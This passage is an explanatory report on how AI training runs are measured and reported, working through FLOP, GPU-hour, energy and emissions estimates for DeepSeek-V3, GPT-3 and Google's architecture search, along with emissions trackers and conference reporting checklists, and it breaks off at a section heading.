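# How reporting on AI training runs moved from energy accounting to compute governance

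## What can be reported about a training run, and how the figures relate

Software trains an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits its training data. A training run is one such job, from the first adjustment to the last. For a large language model, the data are text split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and the run uses thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. The chips consume electricity throughout the run, and the data centre uses additional electricity to cool them.

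Since 2019, researchers have asked AI developers to publish the hardware, hours and energy used in their training runs, at first to count carbon emissions. Since 2023, laws have used a related quantity, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, to decide which models to regulate. This second practice belongs to compute governance, the use of computing power as a means of overseeing AI. Both practices draw on the same few measurements. Whether the second grew out of the first depends partly on how far figures collected for one purpose can serve the other.

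### Hardware, hours, energy and operations

Hardware means the type and number of chips. Reports usually give hours as GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip allotted for one hour, whether or not it is doing any work, so 2,048 chips allotted for a day count as 49,152 GPU-hours even if a network fault leaves half of them idle for part of the day. Reports give energy in kilowatt-hours or, for large runs, gigawatt-hours (1 GWh is a million kWh).

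A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP per second. Counting conventions differ because chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, warns that some measuring software counts this pair as one FLOP. Chip makers usually count it as two when they advertise a chip's speed, and Epoch AI does the same. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

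All these totals also depend on an accounting boundary, the rule for which activities count towards a reported total. Many published figures cover only the final training run, which produced the released model, and omit the experiments and failed runs before it. Readers can learn almost nothing from even a perfect figure for one model's training run about the company's wider compute allocation, which is how it divides its computing capacity among uses such as research, training and serving customers.

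### Counting operations from the model's design

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the company published enough to do the calculation in two ways. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

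For models of this general family, the design method is one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, which adds 4. Tokens count each time the model sees them. Where only part of the model runs on each token, the formula needs the active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, specifies. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives

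6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in this calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high. It would also wrongly place the model far above the European Union AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

Even with the right parameters, the formula gives a slightly low figure because it leaves out part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the same text and requires more computation as the text gets longer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a training figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. (The paper prints the unit as "GFLOPS", which normally means a rate,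 but the figure is a count.) Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% above the formula's result.

The short formula's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would be close enough for the European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models accept any estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. It would be too rough for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, whose *Issue Brief* endorses approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

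### Counting operations from the hardware

The other route starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × maximum FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, the long main stage in which the model learns to predict text. It used H800 chips, a variant of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA built to comply with American export rules. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 gives 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The maximum speed comes from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet, which lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. An asterisk marks that figure because it assumes a technique that skips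 zeros in the data. Ordinary training does not use this technique, so the relevant maximum is half as large, about 989 trillion. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and quicker to process, the maximum doubles to about 1,979 trillion.

DeepSeek's chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the time used if they had run at their maximum 16-bit speed. The design method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 35%, or about 17% against the 8-bit maximum. Neither maximum is exactly the right denominator, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit form and the rest at higher precision. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless the number format is stated. The format affects only the speed, not the FLOP count, since both the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

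Zhao and colleagues later published figures that can be used to check this result. They reported a utilisation of 38.94% of the 16-bit maximum, or 43.73% including attention operations that efficient software can skip. The attention computation that the short formula omits accounts almost exactly for the difference between 35% and 39%. With it included, 3.7 × 10^24 divided by 9.5 × 10^24 is 39%. Their throughput also fits, since processing 14.8 trillion tokens at 272.8 billion a day on 2,048 chips takes 54 days, or about 2.67 million GPU-hours.

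Most outsiders know little more than the hours and the name of the chip. Applying Epoch AI's typical range of utilisation to DeepSeek's hours gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and this wide range is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a cruder method for first screening, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and makes no allowance for utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3 this would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, just under the European threshold, and 1.9 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak, well over it. These figures are legitimate as upper limits, but as estimates they would be too high by a factor of three to six.

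The chip name can also mislead, because NVIDIA sold the H800 in more than one form. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, lists a peak 16-bit speed for the plug-in card about a quarter lower than that of the version DeepSeek used. A reader who assumed DeepSeek used the card would calculate a utilisation of 45% from the same hours.

### From hours to energy and emissions

The conversion to energy looks similar:

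energy = GPU-hours × average power per chip × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add a tenth. Emissions then follow from the energy and the carbon intensity of the grid, meaning the carbon dioxide that power stations release for each kilowatt-hour they supply:

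emissions = energy × carbon intensity

No measured power figure was available for DeepSeek-V3, so Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assumed an average of 350 watts per chip. They multiplied this by 2.79 million GPU-hours and a PUE of 1.1 to get 1.07 GWh. The GPU-hours are DeepSeek's total for all stages of the final training run and exclude earlier research and experiments. At China's national average of 0.51 kg per kWh, that energy use corresponds to 548 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

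The energy and emissions figures both depend on the assumed power draw of 350 watts per chip. Raza and colleagues got this number by halving the chip's rated maximum of 700 watts, on the assumption of 50% utilisation. At the full 700 watts, the same hours would have consumed 2.15 GWh and produced twice the emissions. The case for halving is weak. Raza and colleagues justify it by the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token. That design reduces the computation per token, but not necessarily the chip's utilisation. Power also does not fall in proportion to utilisation, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws current. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put typical power draw at 60–80% of the rated maximum, which would give 1.3 to 1.7 GWh for this run.

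A second gap also lowers the estimate. PUE compares the power used by the whole building with that used by all its computing equipment, but the formula multiplies it by the power of the GPUs alone, which leaves out the processors, memory and network gear in the same servers. Epoch AI corrects for this with a factor of 1.82, taken from an NVIDIA server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight GPUs account for 5.6. With that factor and chips at full power, DeepSeek's GPU-hours would correspond to 3.9 GWh. This is an upper bound based on rated maximums, and the true figure was probably lower, but it is more than three and a half times the published estimate for the same GPU-hours.

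A training run's emissions also depend on where its electricity came from. Raza and colleagues varied their assumptions about power, PUE and grid together and got between 301 and 984 tonnes. They name the grid as the largest source of uncertainty, since a data centre in a Chinese region with plentiful hydropower would emit far less than the national average implies. These figures cover only operational emissions, which come from the electricity used to run the hardware. Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing it, need a separate calculation with data on the chips. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, estimated the manufacturing impact of graphics cards released between 2013 and 2023 and found that it rose throughout. A developer that replaces its chips often may therefore use less electricity per operation but increase its embodied emissions.

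### What each conversion needs

GPU-hours alone do not determine a run's energy use or its compute. After DeepSeek's original run, NVIDIA pretrained the DeepSeek-V3 design on its newer GB300 machines at 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip, roughly four times the rate DeepSeek achieved. Repeating the original run at that speed would take about a quarter of the GPU-hours for the same training compute. The two runs would therefore count the same under a rule written in FLOP but very differently under one written in GPU-hours.

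| Conversion | Facts needed besides the starting figure | Result for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design to compute | Active parameters, tokens including repeats, cost of attention | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours to compute | Exact chip version, number format, utilisation | 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 30–50% of the 16-bit maximum |
| GPU-hours to energy | Average power per chip, power of the rest of the server, PUE | 1.07 to 3.9 GWh |
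| Energy to operational emissions | Carbon intensity of the grid at the place and time of the run | 548 tonnes from 1.07 GWh at China's average |

Researchers do convert operations to energy when they have no better option. Morand and colleagues wanted to estimate the training energy of 825 notable AI systems but found both a training duration and a chip count for only 112. For another 93, they divided the reported FLOP by the chip's maximum speed and corrected the result with a fitted performance ratio of about 27%. Applying that ratio to DeepSeek-V3 at the chip's maximum 16-bit speed would give 3.4 million GPU-hours of pretraining, 28% more than DeepSeek reported. An error of that size would matter for one company's energy bill, though it hardly matters for a trend across a decade of exponential growth.

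Energy and compute accounts can also differ because they deliberately count different things. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The European Commission lets providers leave these repeated operations out of training compute. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes them, arguing that they add nothing to the model's capabilities, and it excludes discarded versions of a model too. An electricity meter records the energy used for all of this work. There is good reason to include failed experiments when counting carbon, but to leave them out when using FLOP as a proxy for a model's abilities.

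### Disclosure, reporting and verification

Public disclosure means publishing a figure where anyone can read it, in a research paper or in a model card, the document that developers publish with a model to describe how they made it and what it is for. A disclosure norm exists when people in a field share an expectation that developers will report a figure, whether or not a law requires it. Reporting under such norms can be incomplete. When Raza and colleagues checked the model cards of five base models in March 2026, four gave GPU-hours and four gave emissions, but only one gave energy use, which links the two. A reader of the other cards cannot tell whether a low emissions figure reflects an efficient run or a clean grid.

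Reporting to a regulator is separate from reporting to the public. A company whose model meets the European threshold must notify the European Commission. The Commission lets the company choose its own estimation method but expects it to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission may therefore learn more than any model card contains without the public learning anything. A company can also publish a figure that no authority has asked for, as DeepSeek did.

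Verification means checking a reported figure against evidence that the reporting party does not control. Very little of the DeepSeek-V3 arithmetic can be checked this way. Anyone can count the model's parameters because DeepSeek released it, but the figures for tokens, hours and utilisation all come from the company. Their close agreement is good evidence of careful bookkeeping. Comparing them would expose a clumsy error but not a consistent understatement. If DeepSeek had halved both the reported tokens and the reported hours, the implied utilisation would still have been 35%.

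Outside evidence might come from an electricity supplier or a chip seller, and using it would require the same conversions in reverse. If a trustworthy meter showed that a run on H800 chips had used 2 GWh, the run could have taken anywhere from 1.4 to 5.2 million GPU-hours under the range of power assumptions in the table. If utilisation could also be anywhere between 30% and 50%, the highest training compute consistent with the meter reading would be six times the lowest.

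## The 2019 carbon estimates and Google's correction

In June 2019, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst attempted conversions of this kind for the leading language models of the time, with far less to work from than DeepSeek later published. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, reviewed 754 notable AI models and found no energy or emissions figure from any developer between 2010 and 2018. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, therefore had to build their own. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.)

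### Sampled power and published hours

Strubell and colleagues studied four models: ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and the Transformer. They trained each model for up to a day, usually on a single NVIDIA Titan X card, and repeatedly measured the power drawn by the GPU and CPU. They took the chip counts and full training times from the developers' papers. To convert power and training time into emissions, they used a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58, the global average for data centres, and the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

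The larger version of the Transformer trained for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs. At a combined 1,515 watts, that came to 201 kWh and 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2-equivalent. The estimate for BERT was 1,438 pounds, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States. GPT-2 trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whose power draw was not public, so Strubell and colleagues gave its rental cost but no emissions figure.

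These amounts are small. The totals grew when the researchers also counted the work that comes before a final training run. Developing one of their own earlier models took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days and 27 years of GPU time. They estimated the whole project's emissions at 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes), compared with 39 pounds for training the model once. This is the best-supported result in the paper because the hours came from the researchers' own complete logs.

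Strubell and colleagues' most famous figure was an estimate of the emissions from a Google project. Google researchers had used neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best, to find an improved model called the Evolved Transformer. They had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the larger Transformer on eight P100 GPUs. This gave 274,120 hours on an eight-GPU machine, 656 MWh of electricity and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent. They put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, so the search's estimated emissions were about the same as those of five cars.

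MIT Technology Review (2019) opened its story by saying that training "common large AI models" could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Further down, it explained that BERT, the highest-emitting model trained without a search, had emitted about 1,400 pounds. Other outlets dropped the distinction. In December 2020, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation gave the five-car figure as an estimate for training "an AI model". In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine still repeated the claim.

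Strubell and colleagues wanted papers to report training time, computing resources and sensitivity to hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training), but did not ask for a carbon figure. Someone who wants to retrain a model on new data needs to know how long one run takes and how many runs they will need to find good settings. Because training time depends on the chip, Strubell's team also wanted a standard measure that was independent of hardware. They suggested "gigaflops required to convergence", the billions of operations needed before a model stops improving.

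### The case for counting operations

A month later, in *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made counting operations their main proposal. They worked at or with the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and they argued that the field rewarded accuracy regardless of the computation it required. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75% to 90% of those from each conference aimed mainly to improve accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted reviewers to value efficiency too, partly for the climate and partly so that students with only a laptop could still do publishable work.

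"Green AI" argued that a measure of efficiency should give the same result in different laboratories, and it rejected most candidates on that ground. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid and the time of day. Electricity use and running time both depend on the chip, and running time also depends on the number of cores and whatever else the machine is doing. A parameter count is independent of hardware, but models use their parameters differently. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but performs far fewer operations. FLOP avoids these problems because a researcher can calculate it from the model's design alone.

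Schwartz and colleagues conceded that FLOP doesn't capture the energy a model uses for memory, and that two implementations of the same model can do different amounts of work. They also wanted to count more than the Frontier Model Forum now recommends. Their formula for the compute used to produce a result multiplies the compute needed to process one example by the size of the dataset and the number of tuning experiments, so it includes failed attempts.

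Environmental reporting had thus adopted FLOP, the unit that regulators would use from 2023, but did not originate it. People were already counting the operations in training runs before the carbon papers appeared. *Green AI* opens with a chart of training compute growing 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, which Schwartz and colleagues took from a 2018 post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. The environmental field also did not commit strongly to FLOP. A 2025 review, also called *Green AI*, describes the definition by Schwartz and colleagues as the field's anchor, yet classifies it, along with several others, under energy use or carbon footprint.

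### Where the factor of 88 came from

Google answered the estimate for its search in April 2021. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to the company's internal measurements, and their group included everyone who had written the original search paper. They put the search at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than 284. Applying their corrections one at a time gives the following:

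| Correction | Estimate falls by a factor of | Remaining estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model in the search | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Smaller batches of data per step | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's TPUs in place of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| PUE of 1.10 in place of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |

The top two rows correct a misreading of how the search worked. To save time and money, Google's software tested candidates on a cut-down task, using the smaller Transformer and batches of 4,096 tokens, and scaled up only the winning designs. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the whole search used the larger Transformer and batches of 32,768 tokens. This made their estimate 18.7 times too high, regardless of which organisation ran the search or what hardware it used.

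The bottom two rows together account for a factor of about five, which comes from replacing an average data centre with older GPUs by Google's own building and chips. The electricity supply made almost no difference, because the grid serving Google's data centre in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive as the American average.

The factor of 88 therefore overstates Strubell and colleagues' mistake. They had labelled their figure as an estimate for P100 GPUs, and for that scenario only the factor of 18.7 is an error. Even this may be slightly too large, because they had put each P100 and its share of the server at 189 watts, while Google measured an average of 271. At 271 watts, the correctly sized search would have emitted about 22 tonnes on P100s in an average data centre, which makes the original estimate thirteen times too high.

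### An error that publication would have prevented

On one reading of the episode, outsiders got the number wrong, and the table published by Strubell and colleagues supports this. It has a second row for the search, which gives 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly the 32,633 hours that Patterson and colleagues later used. Strubell and colleagues had calculated the TPU row from the speed of the smaller model and the GPU row from the speed of the larger one, so the two rows described different workloads. The rental costs should have raised suspicion, because they were at least $943,000 on GPUs and $44,000 on TPUs, a more than twentyfold difference. For BERT, which also had a row for each kind of chip, the difference was less than twofold.

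The same TPU row also supports the opposite reading, that Google had not published what outsiders needed. Strubell and colleagues had the right number of TPU hours but could not convert it to carbon, because Google had not disclosed the chip's power draw. Patterson and colleagues published that figure, 208 watts, two years later. With it, and with the global and American averages for everything else, Strubell and colleagues would have estimated 4.6 tonnes, within a factor of 1.5 of Google's own estimate.

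Patterson and colleagues accepted part of the blame. They wrote that information about the search "was scattered in several subsections" of the original paper, and concluded that developers should calculate and publish their own energy use and emissions, since outsiders can rarely reconstruct them afterwards. That lesson seems the stronger reading of the episode. Careful reviewers might have caught the mismatch between the two rows, but only Google could have supplied the right figure, and it took 22 months to do so.

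Outsiders could not fully check Google's corrected estimate either. Google publishes the PUE of its data centres, but the 208-watt figure and the length of the search come from internal records. Patterson and colleagues could locate the error in the 2019 estimate because all of its assumptions were public. Neither side faced any formal consequence, but readers were misled. By 2022, according to Google's researchers, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study as a source on the emissions of AI models.

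Some of those papers made a much larger mistake than the original one, by treating the emissions from the search as those from training a single model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, put the emissions from training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer at 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes estimated for the search. They also argued that a search can save more emissions than it produces. Google had reused the design to train a chatbot called Meena, which by their estimate saved 48.5 tonnes, fifteen times what the search had emitted. This argument mainly applies to searches whose designs other projects adopt.

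### GPT-3, from operations to tonnes

At Strubell's suggestion, the 2021 paper also covered five large language models, four from Google and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI model, GPT-3, had by far the largest footprint. OpenAI had published its training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, but no energy figure. It then told Google's researchers privately that each V100 GPU had run at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s and drawn 330 watts, including its share of the server, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. From there the calculation is short:

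3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.55 million GPU-hours × 0.33 kW × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 MWh

1,287 MWh × 0.429 tonnes per MWh ≈ 552 tonnes

Patterson and colleagues could estimate the carbon emissions from training GPT-3 only because OpenAI had published its FLOP count. The result is still partly a guess. They had no carbon intensity figure for the Microsoft data centre where GPT-3 trained, so they used the American average, as Strubell and colleagues had done for Google. The only evidence readers have for the speed, power and PUE is a private message.

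The total is nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes, or almost the lifetime emissions of ten cars by the 2019 comparison, and it covers one training run with no architecture search. Press reports in 2019 had overstated the emissions of ordinary models, but within a year the largest models exceeded the reported figure. Luccioni and colleagues make the same point with developers' own later figures of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family.

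### The call to publish, and the forecast

Google's researchers at first followed their own advice to report emissions. *Primer* (2021) reported 2.06 tonnes for a new architecture search. The paper scaled the earlier search's 3.2 tonnes to account for fewer chip-days, a slightly better PUE and a cleaner grid. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues recommended that machine-learning papers state their emissions, so that researchers would compete on more than model quality and readers would no longer have to rely on reconstructed estimates.

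Google's researchers also rejected FLOP as a substitute for measuring energy. Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, so a model that performs fewer operations can still use more electricity. At Google, machine learning accounted for 70–80% of all operations but at most 15% of energy use. This objection applies to FLOP as a measure of energy, but not as a rough sign of a model's abilities, which is how regulators use it. The researchers were discouraging the use of FLOP in environmental reports a year before governments began to write it into rules.

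Few developers took up the recommendation. Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of notable models with a direct energy or emissions figure peaked at 10% in 2022, and that by early 2025 most new ones were released without enough information for outsiders to estimate either. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, added an emissions field in 2022, but Wang, Ming and colleagues report in *Hugging Carbon* (2026) that fewer than 0.2% of the site's models use it. They estimated that training 5,227 popular models emitted 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, but had to infer most of the missing data.

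Patterson and colleagues made the forecast in the title of their 2022 paper conditional on everyone in the field adopting efficient model designs, specialised chips, cloud data centres and clean locations. If that happened, they predicted, total emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030. They showed that the four practices together could cut the emissions of training a Transformer-quality model 747-fold in four years. Their evidence that such savings could offset growth came only from Google, where machine learning used between 10% and 15% of the company's energy in each of the three weeks they measured, one each in April 2019, 2020 and 2021.

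Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, extended their earlier study of notable AI systems and found that the energy use and emissions of training runs had grown exponentially since 2012. Growth continued even in scenarios where they assumed electricity became cleaner each year from 2019, by as much as 25% a year. They estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 32.8 GWh, about 25 times the figure for GPT-3, although they had only outside estimates of GPT-4's hardware and training time.

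Chips and algorithms became more efficient, as Patterson and colleagues had expected, but developers used the gains to train larger models. Morand and colleagues call this consistent with a rebound effect, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Their data cover individual runs for 234 of 897 systems, while the forecast covered the whole field's total, and the decade is not over. But with the largest runs still growing, the total could have levelled off only if developers had trained fewer models, and Morand and colleagues found that the number of releases was also rising.

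## Conference checklists and emissions trackers

When Google's researchers urged developers in 2021 to publish their own energy figures, other researchers had already released free software for producing them. Few papers contained such figures at the time. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) examined a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 46 named the hardware, 45 gave some kind of running time, one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions.

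Henderson and colleagues suspected that the effort of measuring energy use and emissions discouraged researchers from reporting them. A researcher had to use different software to collect power readings from different kinds of chip, then find out the carbon intensity of the local grid. If they were right, easier tools should have led to more reporting.

### A calculator for finished runs

The simplest tool is ML CO2 Impact, a web form introduced in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019). Users enter the chip type, training time and server location, and the calculator multiplies the chip's rated maximum power by the hours and by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. A 300-watt chip that ran for 100 hours would count as 30 kWh. According to the calculator's original data, that energy would emit 0.6 kg of CO2-equivalent in Montreal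 and 22 kg at Microsoft's site in Des Moines, Iowa.

Anyone can fill in the form after a run has ended, because it needs only facts that a paper might already contain. The estimate is rough because it is based on the chip's maximum power throughout the run, leaves out the rest of the server, and treats each data centre as using the same mix of electricity as its neighbours. Lacoste and colleagues conceded a large margin of error, since organisations disclosed so little about their emissions. Their data listed 737 grams per kWh for Microsoft's site in Des Moines but 566 for Google's in Council Bluffs, though both are in Iowa.

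### What a tracker reads and what it assumes

A tracker is a small program that runs alongside the training job and takes readings as it goes. Henderson and colleagues released one called experiment-impact-tracker. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, followed with another, and a third, CodeCarbon, later became the most popular. The user adds a few lines of code to the training program, and the tracker then works through roughly these steps:

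1. It asks the chips how much power they are drawing. NVIDIA's GPUs supply this figure through the company's management software, and Intel's processors have built-in energy counters, which can also cover memory.
2. It multiplies each power reading by the time since the last one and adds up the results to get the energy used.
3. If several jobs share the machine, it may assign only part of that energy to the job in question.
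4. It may multiply the total by a PUE to allow for cooling and other overheads.
5. It guesses the machine's location from its internet address, looks up the carbon intensity of the grid there, and converts the energy into emissions.

Only the first two steps rely on hardware readings, and even these have gaps. CodeCarbon, for example, estimates memory's power draw with a formula, according to *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026).

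The third step depends on what the tracker's designers think a user is responsible for. Intel's counters cover the whole machine, so two researchers who ran jobs on it at the same time would both report all of the processor's energy. Henderson and colleagues avoided this double counting by dividing the energy according to use, so a job responsible for 25% of the processor's activity is assigned 25% of its energy. Anthony and colleagues counted all the power the chips drew, including idle power, because the user had reserved them and nobody else could use them. Two trackers can therefore give different totals for the same job even when both work correctly.

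Carbontracker and experiment-impact-tracker both originally used a PUE of 1.58, as Strubell and colleagues had, though Carbontracker later switched to 1.67, a newer global average. In a Google data centre with a PUE of 1.10, the 1.58 default would make the energy figure 44% too high. Users of experiment-impact-tracker can enter their own value.

The grid data in the early versions were patchy too. Experiment-impact-tracker had live carbon-intensity data only for California, where a job run by day produced about two thirds of the emissions of the same job at night. Carbontracker had live data only for Denmark and Great Britain. Everywhere else, including outside Europe, it used the European Union's average for 2017.

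Carbontracker can also predict a run's footprint after one epoch (one pass through the training data), so the user can stop a run that would emit too much. In tests on medical-image models, its energy predictions were off by 4.9% to 19.1%. Anthony and colleagues measured this error against Carbontracker's own later readings, so it does not show how close the predictions were to the true consumption.

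None of these trackers counts operations. A complete log gives power, time and how busy the chips were, but a reader would still need other information to calculate training compute. The operation count (FLOP) can't replace the log either. When Henderson and colleagues ran a range of image-recognition models, differences in FLOP explained only about 8% of the variation in energy use, compared with 99.9% among versions of a single design, VGG. FLOP is therefore a good guide to energy only when comparing models of the same type.

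Anthony and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they estimated GPT-3's footprint. They had OpenAI's FLOP count but no hours or power readings, so they assumed the chips had run at their maximum speed of 130 trillion FLOP/s. This gave 189 MWh and 85 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. OpenAI later gave Google's researchers the real speed, which was less than a fifth of the assumed one. The Google researchers' energy estimate was nearly seven times as high.

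### Checking the trackers against a meter

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested the tools against an ordinary plug-in energy meter. He plugged a workstation into the meter and filmed the meter's display while the machine ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's readings rose and fell with the meter's but were consistently 20–30% too low. The method behind ML CO2 Impact assumed that the GPU drew a constant 300 watts, which was too high for the smallest models and too low for the largest, one of which made the workstation draw 534 watts.

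Fischer tested models in use. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models* (2023) instead compares trackers with meters during training, on servers and a personal computer, and also finds that the trackers mostly give lower readings than the meters.

| Tool | Test | Reading compared with the meter |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | Fischer, models in use | 20% to 30% too low |
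| CodeCarbon | *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, training | 20% too low to 2% too high |
| Carbontracker | *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, training | 15% to 36% too low |
| ML CO2 Impact | Fischer, models in use | 40% too low to 40% too high |

Only one reading was higher than the meter's, and it is doubtful because the meter on that server took a single measurement during the whole experiment. Experiment-impact-tracker was also tested in 2023, but its results are hard to interpret because the paper's table puts its readings at 13% to 63% of the meter's, while the text describes them as higher.

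Trackers tend to underestimate energy use because software can measure only the components that report their own power, which leaves out losses in the power supply, for example. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example training run in which the gap between CodeCarbon and a power meter stayed constant. A researcher could measure such a gap once and add it to later readings. But Fischer found that errors grew with the size of the model, so a correction measured on a small model might be too small for a large one.

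CodeCarbon's 20–30% error is modest compared with others in this field. The 2019 estimate for Google's architecture search was 18.7 times too high, and choosing Des Moines instead of Montreal in the web form multiplies the result by 37. But CodeCarbon's error is consistently in the same direction, and Fischer concludes that earlier studies based on the tool underestimated energy use.

Researchers with their own workstation can repeat Fischer's check with a meter that costs less than €10. In a data centre, they would need a meter at each power outlet. People who only read the paper can't check the figure at all. Because the author decides when to switch the tracker on and which log to publish, even an accurate tracker doesn't verify the published figure.

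### What the checklists ask

While some researchers were building trackers, conferences began asking everyone who submitted a paper about the computing behind it. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a leading language-processing conference, asked authors to describe their computing infrastructure and give the average running time "or estimated energy cost", so they could leave out energy altogether. For searches over hyperparameters, it also asked for the exact number of training runs. Complete answers would have given readers nearly everything they needed to calculate GPU-hours, including the hours spent on tuning.

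NeurIPS explained why it had its own checklist in a 2021 blog post and still used it in 2025. In an early template, *neurips checklist*, NeurIPS asked whether authors had included "the total amount of compute and the type of resources used". Strubell and colleagues had requested similar information in 2019, and neither request mentions carbon.

NeurIPS later changed the question. In the 2024 template, authors state whether their paper gives enough information about processors, memory and running time for others to reproduce each experiment. NeurIPS moved the request for total compute into the guidance below the question, where it also tells authors to disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the experiments in the paper. The newer version thus covers failed and preliminary work more explicitly, but its main question is about reproducing experiments, and the project's total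 is of little use for that.

The conference's guidelines, in a copy titled *paper information checklist*, let authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and add an optional justification of a sentence or two. "N/a" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, so authors who never recorded their GPU-hours could choose it. Under the 2024 template's instructions, which remain in the text of *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024), answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection.

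ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language-processing conferences, is slightly stricter. Authors who answer "yes" must say which section contains the information, and those who answer "no" must explain why. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. They can check whether that section mentions GPUs or hours, but they have no independent record to compare it with.

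### Emissions fields and a survey of authors

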